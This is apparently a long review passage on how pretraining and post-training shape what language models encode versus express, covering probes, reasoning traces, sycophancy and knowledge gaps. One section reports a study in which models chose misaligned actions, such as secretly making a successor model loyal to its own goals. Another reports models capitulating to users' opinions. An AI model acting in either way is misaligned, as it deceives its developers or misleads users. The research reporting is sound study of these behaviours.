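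On problems of a familiar length, reinforcement learning improved the model's first attempt but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. Reinforcement learning carried skills over to a new kind of story problem when simple examples of it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0% or 0.1%.

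Reinforcement learning can add something new when a base model has the parts of a solution and occasionally combines them correctly. This best explains the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested math and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so reinforcement learning had less left to add. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable steps lets a model build longer chains of reasoning that it couldn't produce before. In the invented-language experiments, too, models had both word endings but couldn't join them until they had practiced.

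None of these studies measured hidden states. A high pass@k shows that a model can occasionally express a solution, so the dispute is about how post-training changes expression. We can't tell from these results whether the pretrained model's comprehension was already complete.

### Written reasoning and the ceiling claim

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, which makes the ceiling claim much harder to apply. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists 100 swaps. To name the ball's final position immediately, the model has to work through all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. If it writes the position after each swap, each step needs only the last position and the next swap.

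At the end of the question, the hidden states may contain the starting position and every swap but not the final position. The model computes the final position later, using its own text as a record. A probe that looks for the answer at the end of the question could therefore fail even though the model goes on to answer correctly. The last hidden state still limits which token comes next, but it doesn't exist until the model has written the earlier steps.

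*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a general version of this. A model with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems in one pass. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. But the number of steps has to grow with the problem. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), increasing the steps in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what the model can solve, while increasing them in proportion to the length adds considerably more.

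These proofs concern problems that can grow without limit, so we can't use them to tell which exam questions need written steps. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) looked for the final answer in DeepSeek-R1's hidden states. On MMLU questions, probes could identify the answer with accuracy well above chance before the reasoning began. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually, which suggests the model worked it out as it wrote. Part of this difference may come from the probes, because the researchers trained them on MMLU and then applied them to the harder questions.

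If a probe can decode an answer partway through a model's reasoning, the model hasn't necessarily settled on that answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that the probe may detect what the model is about to write rather than its final answer.

Base models can write out their reasoning, but post-training can also teach them to do it more often and for longer. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, reinforcement learning doubled the average response length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. A longer response gives the model more steps of computation. This differs from both adding knowledge and improving how the model expresses what it had already encoded.

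### Where pretraining ends

The stage claim assumes that pretraining and post-training are clearly separate, but developers increasingly put the same kinds of material in both. According to Zhang, Neubig and Yue, mid-training, which comes between the main pretraining and post-training, often includes text written as instructions and responses. SmolLM3's developers used 3.2 trillion tokens in these middle stages and only 37.5 billion tokens, not counting repeats, in post-training.

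*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in mid-training to teach its models the format of the tests. It reused the questions, rewritten as chats, in supervised fine-tuning. If such a model answers well by letter before post-training, that is weak evidence of what it learned from ordinary text. A study that counts mid-training as pretraining will also attribute to pretraining some of the expression that models learned from question-and-answer data.

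Pretraining can even shape how a model behaves as an assistant. Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers would want. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows the percentage of the time that the base models chose the misaligned action.

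| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. They described AI systems in situations like those in the first set of questions and explained the AI's choices, so a model could do well on that set by remembering what AI systems do in such stories. The low figure for the second set shows that the documents about well-behaved AI had an effect beyond the first set. Choosing between two described actions is still very different from acting throughout a real task.

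All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one also trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so bad examples in pretraining don't necessarily lead to worse behavior after post-training. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in mid-training, the last tenth of the base model's training, produced most of the benefit.

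## Why trained models can answer against what they encode

If post-training teaches a model to express what it learned in pretraining, its answers should move closer to what a probe can find in its hidden states. Laubrock tested this on questions with known answers and found that the model's answers moved closer on some questions and further away on others.

### Sensitivity and bias

A model can fail a yes-or-no test because it ranks the cases badly, or because it ranks them well but puts the cutoff between yes and no in the wrong place. In signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, sensitivity is the ability to rank cases, and bias is the tendency to favor one answer.

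Suppose two models judge whether an AI or a person wrote each of four texts. A model's score for a text is the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", so the model answers "AI" when the score is above zero.

| | AI text 1 | AI text 2 | Human text 1 | Human text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Model E | −3 | −4 | −1 | −2 |

Both models answer "human" every time and are right about half of the texts. Moving the cutoff to −2.5 would make Model D right about all four and Model E wrong about all four. Model D has perfect sensitivity and a strong bias, much like Qwen3-0.6B when it answered YES to every logic problem. Model E ranks the texts in reverse order, so no cutoff would make it right about more than half of them.

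Laubrock measured sensitivity as

*d′* = √2 × *z*(AUC)

where AUC is the same ranking score that Villuri and colleagues used for Qwen3-0.6B, here comparing AI texts with human ones, and *z* converts it into standard deviations. An AUC of 0.5 gives a *d′* of 0, 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1.

### Judging who wrote a text

The study covers six base models and their post-trained versions: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model. Each model read 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, all in German, and had to answer whether a person or an AI had written each one. The chat messages had never appeared online, so the models could not have memorized them.

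The table gives *d′* for the probes (the median over all versions) and for the answers (the average over the six models, all given the same plain prompt).

| Texts | Probes | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Post-training lowered sensitivity by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), with declines in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. But the base models were hardly better than chance, so post-training mostly turned a very weak ability into none, or into a slight tendency to get the order backwards. The result also depends on the prompt's wording, since only 8 of the 18 combinations showed a decline with all three prompts that Laubrock tried.

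The probe scores don't show that the models understood anything about authorship. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, and so did a probe on the average input vector of a chat message, before the network had processed it. Since the probes didn't beat these surface-feature baselines, their scores suggest only that the models received information about authorship and failed to use it, not that they had formed a judgment they didn't express.

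### Negated statements

The same study found a large improvement on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes scored at or near the maximum *d′* of 4.54 in every version of every model, but several base models answered badly.

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
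| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Four models improved greatly while their probe scores barely changed, as the staged account predicts. The Gemma figures are less reliable because those base models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False". OLMo 3 and Qwen3 could not improve because their base models already judged every statement correctly.

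Laubrock concludes that the base models had already combined each fact with the negation. The probe scores are weak evidence for this, because the probe was fitted only to negated statements. Such a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't match, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting whether they match and reversing the label, even if the model has ignored the word "not".

Other results in the study suggest that fine-tuning may have taught OLMo 2 and Apertus to apply negation, which is a step in comprehension. A probe fitted to affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked negated statements backwards in the base versions of OLMo 2 (−1.28) and Apertus (−1.43). After supervised fine-tuning, it ranked them correctly (0.69 and 3.05). When the statement came before the question, the Apertus base model's own answers fell to −2.13, roughly what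 one would expect if the model encoded where cities are but did not apply the negation.

### Where fine-tuning made the change

Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock compared the Apertus and OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after this stage, using two methods to find which part of the network had changed.

Model stitching combines the lower layers of either the base or the fine-tuned model with the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, the hybrid's score depended mainly on the lower layers, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the last steps before the answer. Apertus had a *d′* of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the last 24 from the fine-tuned one, it scored 0.59. The reverse combination scored −0.50, worse than either original, so stitching has side effects and these numbers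 are only a rough guide.

In activation patching, researchers run one checkpoint on a prompt, save its hidden states at some layer, and insert the states from chosen positions into the other checkpoint while it processes the same prompt. Halfway up the network, inserting the states for the text changed nothing in either model. Inserting the states for the question and the answer cue after it transferred the whole difference, and raised the fine-tuned Apertus from −0.04 to 0.41. By that depth, the states at those positions already contain information from the text, so the test shows where the difference is but not which computation produced it. In the lower layers of Apertus, the states for the text also carried part of the difference.

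Negation gave a different result in OLMo 2, where fine-tuning changed how the model encodes a negated sentence. At layer 12, inserting only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. The share was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so the encoding had changed even before the model processed the question. In Apertus, the statement's states never transferred more than 23%, and most of the improvement appeared at the answer cue.

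These results don't fit easily with a strict division of labor between the stages. Fine-tuning changed early and middle layers, and in OLMo 2 it clearly changed encoding. An output layer that lags behind the hidden states, as in early pretraining, can't explain these results.

### What 2,000 labeled examples did

Laubrock also ran a training experiment to see what determines the direction of the change. In every run, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs added about 2,000 questions about who had written a news article, with either correct or random labels. The table shows the *d′* of the answers after fine-tuning.

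| Test texts | No added questions | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on random labels taught the model to reply with one of the two answer words, but its sensitivity stayed near zero. The model therefore needed correct labels to learn which features of a text point to an AI.

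Training on the same correct labels made the models' answers about chat messages worse than chance. Features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in these chats, and a word-counting classifier built from the news articles also reversed the labels on the chats. To check whether the model had picked up those features, Laubrock fitted a probe to the base model's representations of news articles and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models fine-tuned on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of models fine-tuned on random labels. Fine-tuning had connected the answer to something the base model already encoded, but that connection was wrong for this kind of text.

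The experiment shows that training data can push answers in either direction. It doesn't explain the decline in the released models, because the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it.

### When a user disagrees

Post-training also changed how much a remark in the prompt shifts the answer. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, between those two prompts. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because their log-odds had become more extreme overall.

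The share of AI texts is at least relevant evidence. Models also give way to users who merely disagree, which researchers call sycophancy and often attribute to post-training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy across 741 checkpoints, including 504 from pretraining, of 30 open models.

Each trial begins with a short story, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend has a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

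capitulation = chance of switching after the opposite opinion − chance of switching after the neutral remark

The subtraction matters because some checkpoints change their first verdict even after a neutral remark. OLMo-3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of its main pretraining stage.

Capitulation usually appeared before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the data began to include instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first published checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B better fits the usual explanation that post-training causes capitulation, since its rate rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning. From base model to final release, capitulation typically changed by 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others.

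Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gives way on under pressure. Huang and Cai tested how well each checkpoint's reaction to pressure predicted the final model's reaction across 240 stories, after accounting for how easily each verdict switched without pressure. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the checkpoint's reaction added nothing to the prediction. For the two main versions of OLMo-3 7B, pretraining checkpoints scored at most 0.15. Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores to 0.53 and 0.89, and preference optimization raised them to 0.92 and 0.91. Subsequent reinforcement learning usually changed little.

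Two models built on the same base can therefore have different weaknesses. On the peanut story, the opposing opinion raised the chance of switching from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3, but from 49% to 60% for Meta's own assistant, which is built on the same Llama base.

It is less clear whether a model still tells right from wrong when it gives way to pressure. Huang and Cai required most checkpoints to distinguish clearly wrong actions from acceptable ones, but they applied no pressure in that test. On factual claims, the user's opinion moved OLMo-3 7B Instruct about as much when the first verdict was correct (0.42) as when it was incorrect (0.38). Those figures average over users who were right and users who were wrong, so we can't tell from them whether the model resists false opinions better than true ones.

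The best hint comes from a regression that predicts the second verdict from the user's opinion, the first verdict and the model's judgment of the story without any conversation. In OLMo-3 7B, the user's opinion had the largest weight at every checkpoint. In the 32-billion-parameter versions, the model's own judgment had more weight (0.70 and 0.78) than the user's opinion (0.48 and 0.51). The larger model's judgment evidently persists in some form under pressure. The study used hidden states only to predict where a model would give in. A direct test would probe the hidden states for the correct verdict when the model abandons it.

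### Facts that a model recognizes but doesn't state

To answer a factual question, a model has to find the answer in its weights as well as express it. Gekhman and colleagues found facts that three models never produced in 1,000 attempts. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. The scores can come from a probe or from the model's output.

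One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but a BMW engine has the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored four of the six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
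| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma is to write them puts three pairs in the right order. Ranking them by how likely Gemma is to call them true gets five pairs right, and ranking them by the probe's score gets all eight. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

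As with the Baichuan classifier on HalluQA, part of this gap arises because the probe only has to rate a given answer, while the model has to recall it. Asking the model to check an answer removes that difference, and in every setting the model's checks ranked answers better than its probability of writing them did. The model can therefore express some of the knowledge that looks hidden when it is asked to check an answer instead of recalling one. The probe still did better than the model's own checks, so recall can't explain the whole gap.

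The practical gain from the probe was small. Across the three models, taking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy with the probe would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples. The study didn't test the models' base versions, so it doesn't show whether post-training narrowed or widened the gap.

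### Facts that fine-tuning cannot reach

A model can also memorize a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with invented people, so they knew exactly what the model had read:

1. They generated 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city.
2. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.
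3. They pretrained a small model from scratch on the biographies alone.
4. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company Anya Briar Forger worked for.
5. They asked the same kinds of questions about the other half.

The model had been trained on the second half's biographies but not on questions about them. To answer those questions, it had to combine a format learned in fine-tuning with facts learned in pretraining, which is how models work according to the staged account.

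With one biography per person, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly and answer the questions it had practiced, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other people. Varying the pretraining text greatly improved that result.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other people |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
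| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in varying orders | 96.6% |

A model more than five times larger, trained on the single biographies for 1,350 passes, didn't do better. A fine-tuning method that leaves most of the original weights unchanged helped only slightly, so fine-tuning hadn't simply erased the facts.

To find what went wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe to predict a person's employer from the model's hidden state early in the biography, when the model had read the name but none of the facts. When the model was pretrained on one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, and it succeeded only immediately before the employer's name. When the model was pretrained on five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the model had read the person's name.

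The first model had linked the employer to the whole sequence of sentences before it, so the birth date, university and major together led to "Meta Platforms", but the name alone didn't. Because a question supplies only the name, the employer never became available in the hidden states, even though the weights contained enough to recite it. This supports a narrow form of the ceiling claim, that fine-tuning could not make the model express facts that the question didn't bring into its hidden states.

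This failure is probably less obvious in ordinary models because web text repeats well-known facts in many forms. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same kind of biographies, also treats variation in the text as crucial for knowledge beyond memorization. Facts that appear in only one wording are the most likely to be affected. Varied wording elsewhere in the data may still help with them, because varying the biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography.

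### What a model can put into words

Models may be able to report only some of their internal contents. Laubrock cites a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that identified a small part of the hidden-state space whose contents a model can put into words. The study also found that post-training shapes what this part contains. If models can report only what is in this part, a probe can detect information elsewhere that the model can't report until further training moves it there.

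A few examples in the prompt don't always help. Even with four, the model in *Structured but Silent* classified queries far less accurately than the probes did.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a math problem is solvable and another to predict whether the model will say that it is. Both worked, and what the model would say was easier to decode in every case. The probes used different directions, which the paper interprets as evidence that the model represents the two things separately. That inference needs care because the measured similarity between two directions can depend on how they are calculated. When Laubrock compared the direction of a model's answers with the direction that separates AI news from human news, the similarity ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 across methods of calculation.

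Researchers can also train a model to describe hidden states in words. Models describe their own states better than other models' states, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage comes from the architecture and doesn't require introspection, since a model already works in its own representational space. A model trained this way works rather like a probe. Its descriptions show what training can extract from the hidden states, which may be more than the model would mention in an ordinary reply.

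Instructions seem to change expression more than encoding, according to Waldis and colleagues (2026), cited by Laubrock. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found a related pattern for system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. In 14 models, probes could identify the type of instruction active at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing. Yet the instructions rearranged the hidden states only at certain layers, and safety instructions hardly did so. The study measured this rearrangement with a similarity score, which Laubrock warns can come out too high when there are few texts and many dimensions.

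However, instructions can also affect what a model encodes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that putting a request to judge a statement before it, rather than giving the statement alone, changes the geometry of the probes that separate true from false. A probe fitted to one prompt may therefore be inaccurate about what the model encodes under another.

### What decides whether the gap closes

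The gap between what a model encodes and what it answers can persist, close or widen after pretraining. The questions a model practices seem to matter more than the stage of training. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and a sample of Apertus's for requests to make the judgments tested in the study. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and Apertus's contained an estimated 2,300 or so. Both models' answers about negated statements improved. Laubrock found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and the models' answers to that question mostly got worse. A search like this can miss unusual wordings, and two models are a small sample, but the experiment with news articles supports the same conclusion.

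Practice can also improve answers only as far as the model's knowledge allows. On affirmative statements about a wide range of facts, OLMo 2's base model already scored 1.79, compared with 2.15 for the probe. Post-training hardly changed its answers, which were limited mostly by what the model knew.

Practice at answering questions has to begin before pretraining ties a fact to the wrong context. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their experiment but mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, where those questions made up most of the training examples. Each person still had only one biography, but the model now answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. The same practice had achieved almost nothing when it came after the model had memorized the biographies. With the questions mixed in, the model learned facts from the questions first and only later connected the biographies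 to those facts.

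## When fluent answers come before understanding

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography per person. It could recite the biographies but usually couldn't answer new questions about them. Other researchers have found models that write well about things they seem not to understand, which looks like the reverse of the claimed order, in which understanding comes first.

### What a model can write early in pretraining

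Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models' predictions with three simple cues: how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the meaning of the preceding words. They fitted one equation to each of 1,418 checkpoints:

log-probability of a word ≈ *a* × log frequency + *b* × log five-word probability + *c* × similarity + constant

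The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and some were not transformers. The test sentences did not appear in any model's training data. In every model, the weights *a*, *b* and *c* changed in the same order. The examples in the table are invented, because the study measured probabilities and didn't collect text.

| Phase | What changes | What a model could write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequency and similarity gain weight. | Common words in no order: "the of and to the" |
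| 2 | Frequency loses weight and five-word sequences gain it. | Phrases that hold together briefly: "at the end of the day of the week" |
| 3 | The weights level off. | Whole sentences, as other cues begin to matter |

When word frequency had the most influence, the cues explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. That share then fell but stayed above half even in the largest models. Michaelov and his co-authors suggest that models do well on standard tests only after passing through this stage.

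A close match with the cues is weak evidence that a model understands nothing. A model that had learned geography and a program that only counted five-word sequences would both predict "France" after "Paris is the capital of". Much of the variation also comes from the difference between common and rare words, while answering a question often requires choosing between similarly common ones, such as "Paris" and "London". A model could match the cues closely overall but differ from them on the words that determine the answer.

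The study didn't examine hidden states, so it can't show whether encoding came later than fluent phrases. Early reliance on short sequences may have kept Pythia from expressing what it had already encoded, which would explain why its answers lagged behind its hidden states at step 512. A model that picks verbs from the nearest words will write "is" after "the cabinet" whether the subject is "key" or "keys", and will be right half the time, as Pythia-1B was. In "The author that admires the senators", the nearest words favor "like" over the correct "likes", and Pythia-1B chose the right verb in only 22% of such prompts.

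### Fluent Tajik and the capital of Japan

In *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B*, Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues (2026) at a small laboratory in Tajikistan trained Qwen3 models on Tajik text and measured fluency and comprehension separately. They measured fluency by the average prediction loss on 488 Tajik passages, where lower is better, and comprehension by 900 questions about the passages, each with four labeled options.

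| Model | Text loss (nats per token) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model | 3.83 | 30.0% |
| 0.6B after all Tajik training | 1.95 | 30.9% |
| 8B original | 2.74 | 57.9% |
| 8B after light training | 2.13 | 58.0% |
| 8B after continued pretraining | 1.58 | 67.8% |
| 8B after continued pretraining and chat examples | 1.63 | 69.3% |

After training, the small model predicted Tajik better than the original 8B model, typically giving the actual next token about 2.2 times as much probability. It still answered questions little better than chance. In replies that the researchers read but didn't score, it wrote fluent Tajik but got facts wrong, for example calling Dushanbe the capital of Japan.

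By contrast, the original 8B model predicted Tajik text poorly but answered more than half of the questions correctly, presumably by using what it had learned in other languages. So the order in which fluency and comprehension develop can differ between models, even within the same family.

The low scores don't prove that the small model failed to understand. It chose the same letter on 55% of the questions, and the released chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, before any Tajik training, chose "A" on 95%. That resembles its habit of answering YES to every logic problem, where a probe found information in the model that its answers didn't show. The 0.6B base model could answer by letter to some extent, since it scored 48.8% on English exam questions in the same format. But without a probe or cloze scoring in Tajik, we can't tell how much poor comprehension contributed to the low scores.

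The comparison between sizes isn't controlled either, because the two models had different starting points, training orders and adapter sizes. Within the 8B model, most of the improvement came from continued pretraining on 375 million tokens of raw text. This fits the comprehension part of the stage claim, although the researchers measured comprehension only through answers.

### Writing better than people, choosing worse

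The idea that models write better than they understand became well known through *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on language tasks. Its hypothesis compares models with people. If *g* is performance at generating, *u* is performance at understanding and *t* is a task, then

*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) implies *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand noticeably more.

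The researchers used 13 datasets, with tasks such as continuing a dialogue or summarizing an article. Crowd workers judged the written responses. In a separate test, people and models tried to pick the right response from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. Choosing was much harder when the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 always picked the right article summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

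In another test, the models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

A model can fit this hypothesis even if it understands better than it writes. Suppose people write a good response 80% of the time and choose the right one 95% of the time, while a model's rates are 85% and 90%. The model writes better than people and chooses worse, but it still chooses better than it writes. The image models in the same paper were also more accurate at choosing than at generating. The paradox therefore doesn't show which ability comes first in a model. It also depends on the assumption that people understand before they produce, which the Dutch children's sentences give reason to doubt.

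Writing and choosing can also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to understanding. Because a good summary can take many forms, a writer can leave out uncertain details, but someone choosing between summaries has to spot the particular errors that the researchers put in. In *GuessBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an acceptable picture of a Minecraft building project for 80 of 100 prompts, but identified only 40% of such projects from pictures. This may have a similar explanation, since many different pictures can show a castle but a guess has to be the right word.

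When only one answer is right, producing it tends to be harder than recognizing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease." The models learned to judge whether a stated fact was true before they could supply the fact themselves. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed the same pattern with stock prices and basketball scores.

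Recognizing a fact may require little knowledge, though. When Davidson and his co-authors changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both versions as true. The models may have been recognizing that two names belonged together. Judging whether a statement is true is also a way of answering, so the study compares two kinds of expression and doesn't measure encoding.

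Other recent tests also mostly favor judging:

- Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many were better at judging language than at producing it. On questions with a false assumption, however, the judging prompt pointed out the assumption and the writing prompt didn't.
- Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, asked models to write as people would have between 1831 and 1930. Reasoning models could usually recognize their own weak answers in a multiple-choice test.
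- *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on answers. The second figure has no guessing baseline, so it may overstate the difference.

These studies count against the popular version of the hypothesis, that models generally write better than they understand. They don't refute the original hypothesis, because none of them repeats the 2023 comparison with people.

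### Defining a concept without being able to use it

Teachers usually assume that a student who can define a haiku can also recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this assumption holds for models. They call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong.

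Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate their own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. When a model had defined the concept correctly, the published failure rates averaged 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

The classification rate is doubled so that guessing would score 1, which means the models were wrong on about 27.5% of the examples. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper describes doubling only the classification rate, and the published standard errors for the other two fit undoubled figures. The models therefore failed about 40% of the time when generating and editing.

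The post's other objections are stronger. Students also memorize definitions that they can't apply, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, which required correct classifications as well as a definition, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got all ten further questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass that test 35% of the time.

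The paper's best-known example is a better fit for the claim that understanding comes before expression than for the reverse. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but wrote a line that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the line didn't rhyme.

Reasoning models contradicted themselves less. When asked whether its own examples were valid, GPT-4o gave an answer that conflicted with what it had set out to write 32% of the time, compared with 1.5% for o3-mini. But reasoning models didn't always use the concepts better. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying, about as good at generating and worse at editing.

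Newer models also fail to apply rules that they can identify. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of questions about a task's rule before acting, but completed only 57.7% of the matching computer tasks. On the robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. A long task, like a long answer, can produce such a gap even when the model has misunderstood nothing, because every step has to be right.

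A task in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shows that success can be a poor measure of understanding. The models had to write sentences whose word counts formed a palindrome. Claude 4.7 Opus worked out the pattern in its reasoning but miscounted by one word in two of the three pairs of sentences. Llama 405B got a perfect score by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order.

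Knowing a concept can make a model worse at checking definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a definition of standby redundancy that left out which component had to fail. GPT-5.2 with reasoning filled in the missing phrase itself and accepted the definition, while models without reasoning pointed out the omission.

### Learning to read and write a language in different layers

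If comprehension and expression can develop in either order, they may depend on different parts of the network. *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (Salim, Ku and Pao, 2026) tested this by training only some of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B on Javanese or Sundanese. The training data was 52,000 instructions and responses, translated into each language with Google Translate.

Training the first layers improved translation from the new language, and training the last layers improved translation into it. Training ten layers at the output end was enough for high accuracy when translating into the new language, while training ten at the input end didn't help with that task. These differences appeared within the first few hundred training steps. Training four layers at each end came within 2% to 3% of training the whole model on later tests, but training eight in the middle hardly helped with word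 translation.

Part of this division comes from the network's structure, because the runs that trained the first layers also trained the input embedding, and the runs that trained the last layers also trained the output layer.

The results also show that a model can learn either skill without the other. It could get much better at producing Javanese words while hardly improving at reading them, and the reverse. But these skills are narrower than comprehension and expression in the staged account. They connect new words to meanings that the model probably already represents, and every translation test requires both reading and writing. The researchers also forced the separation by freezing layers, so the study doesn't show which skill comes first in ordinary training.

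A language model doesn't need separate parts for reading and writing to treat them differently. Marklová and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the same poem after different prompts, without changing the model's weights. Switching from a request to write the poem to a request to rate it changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as rewording the request to write it.

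### Fluent, appropriate and correct

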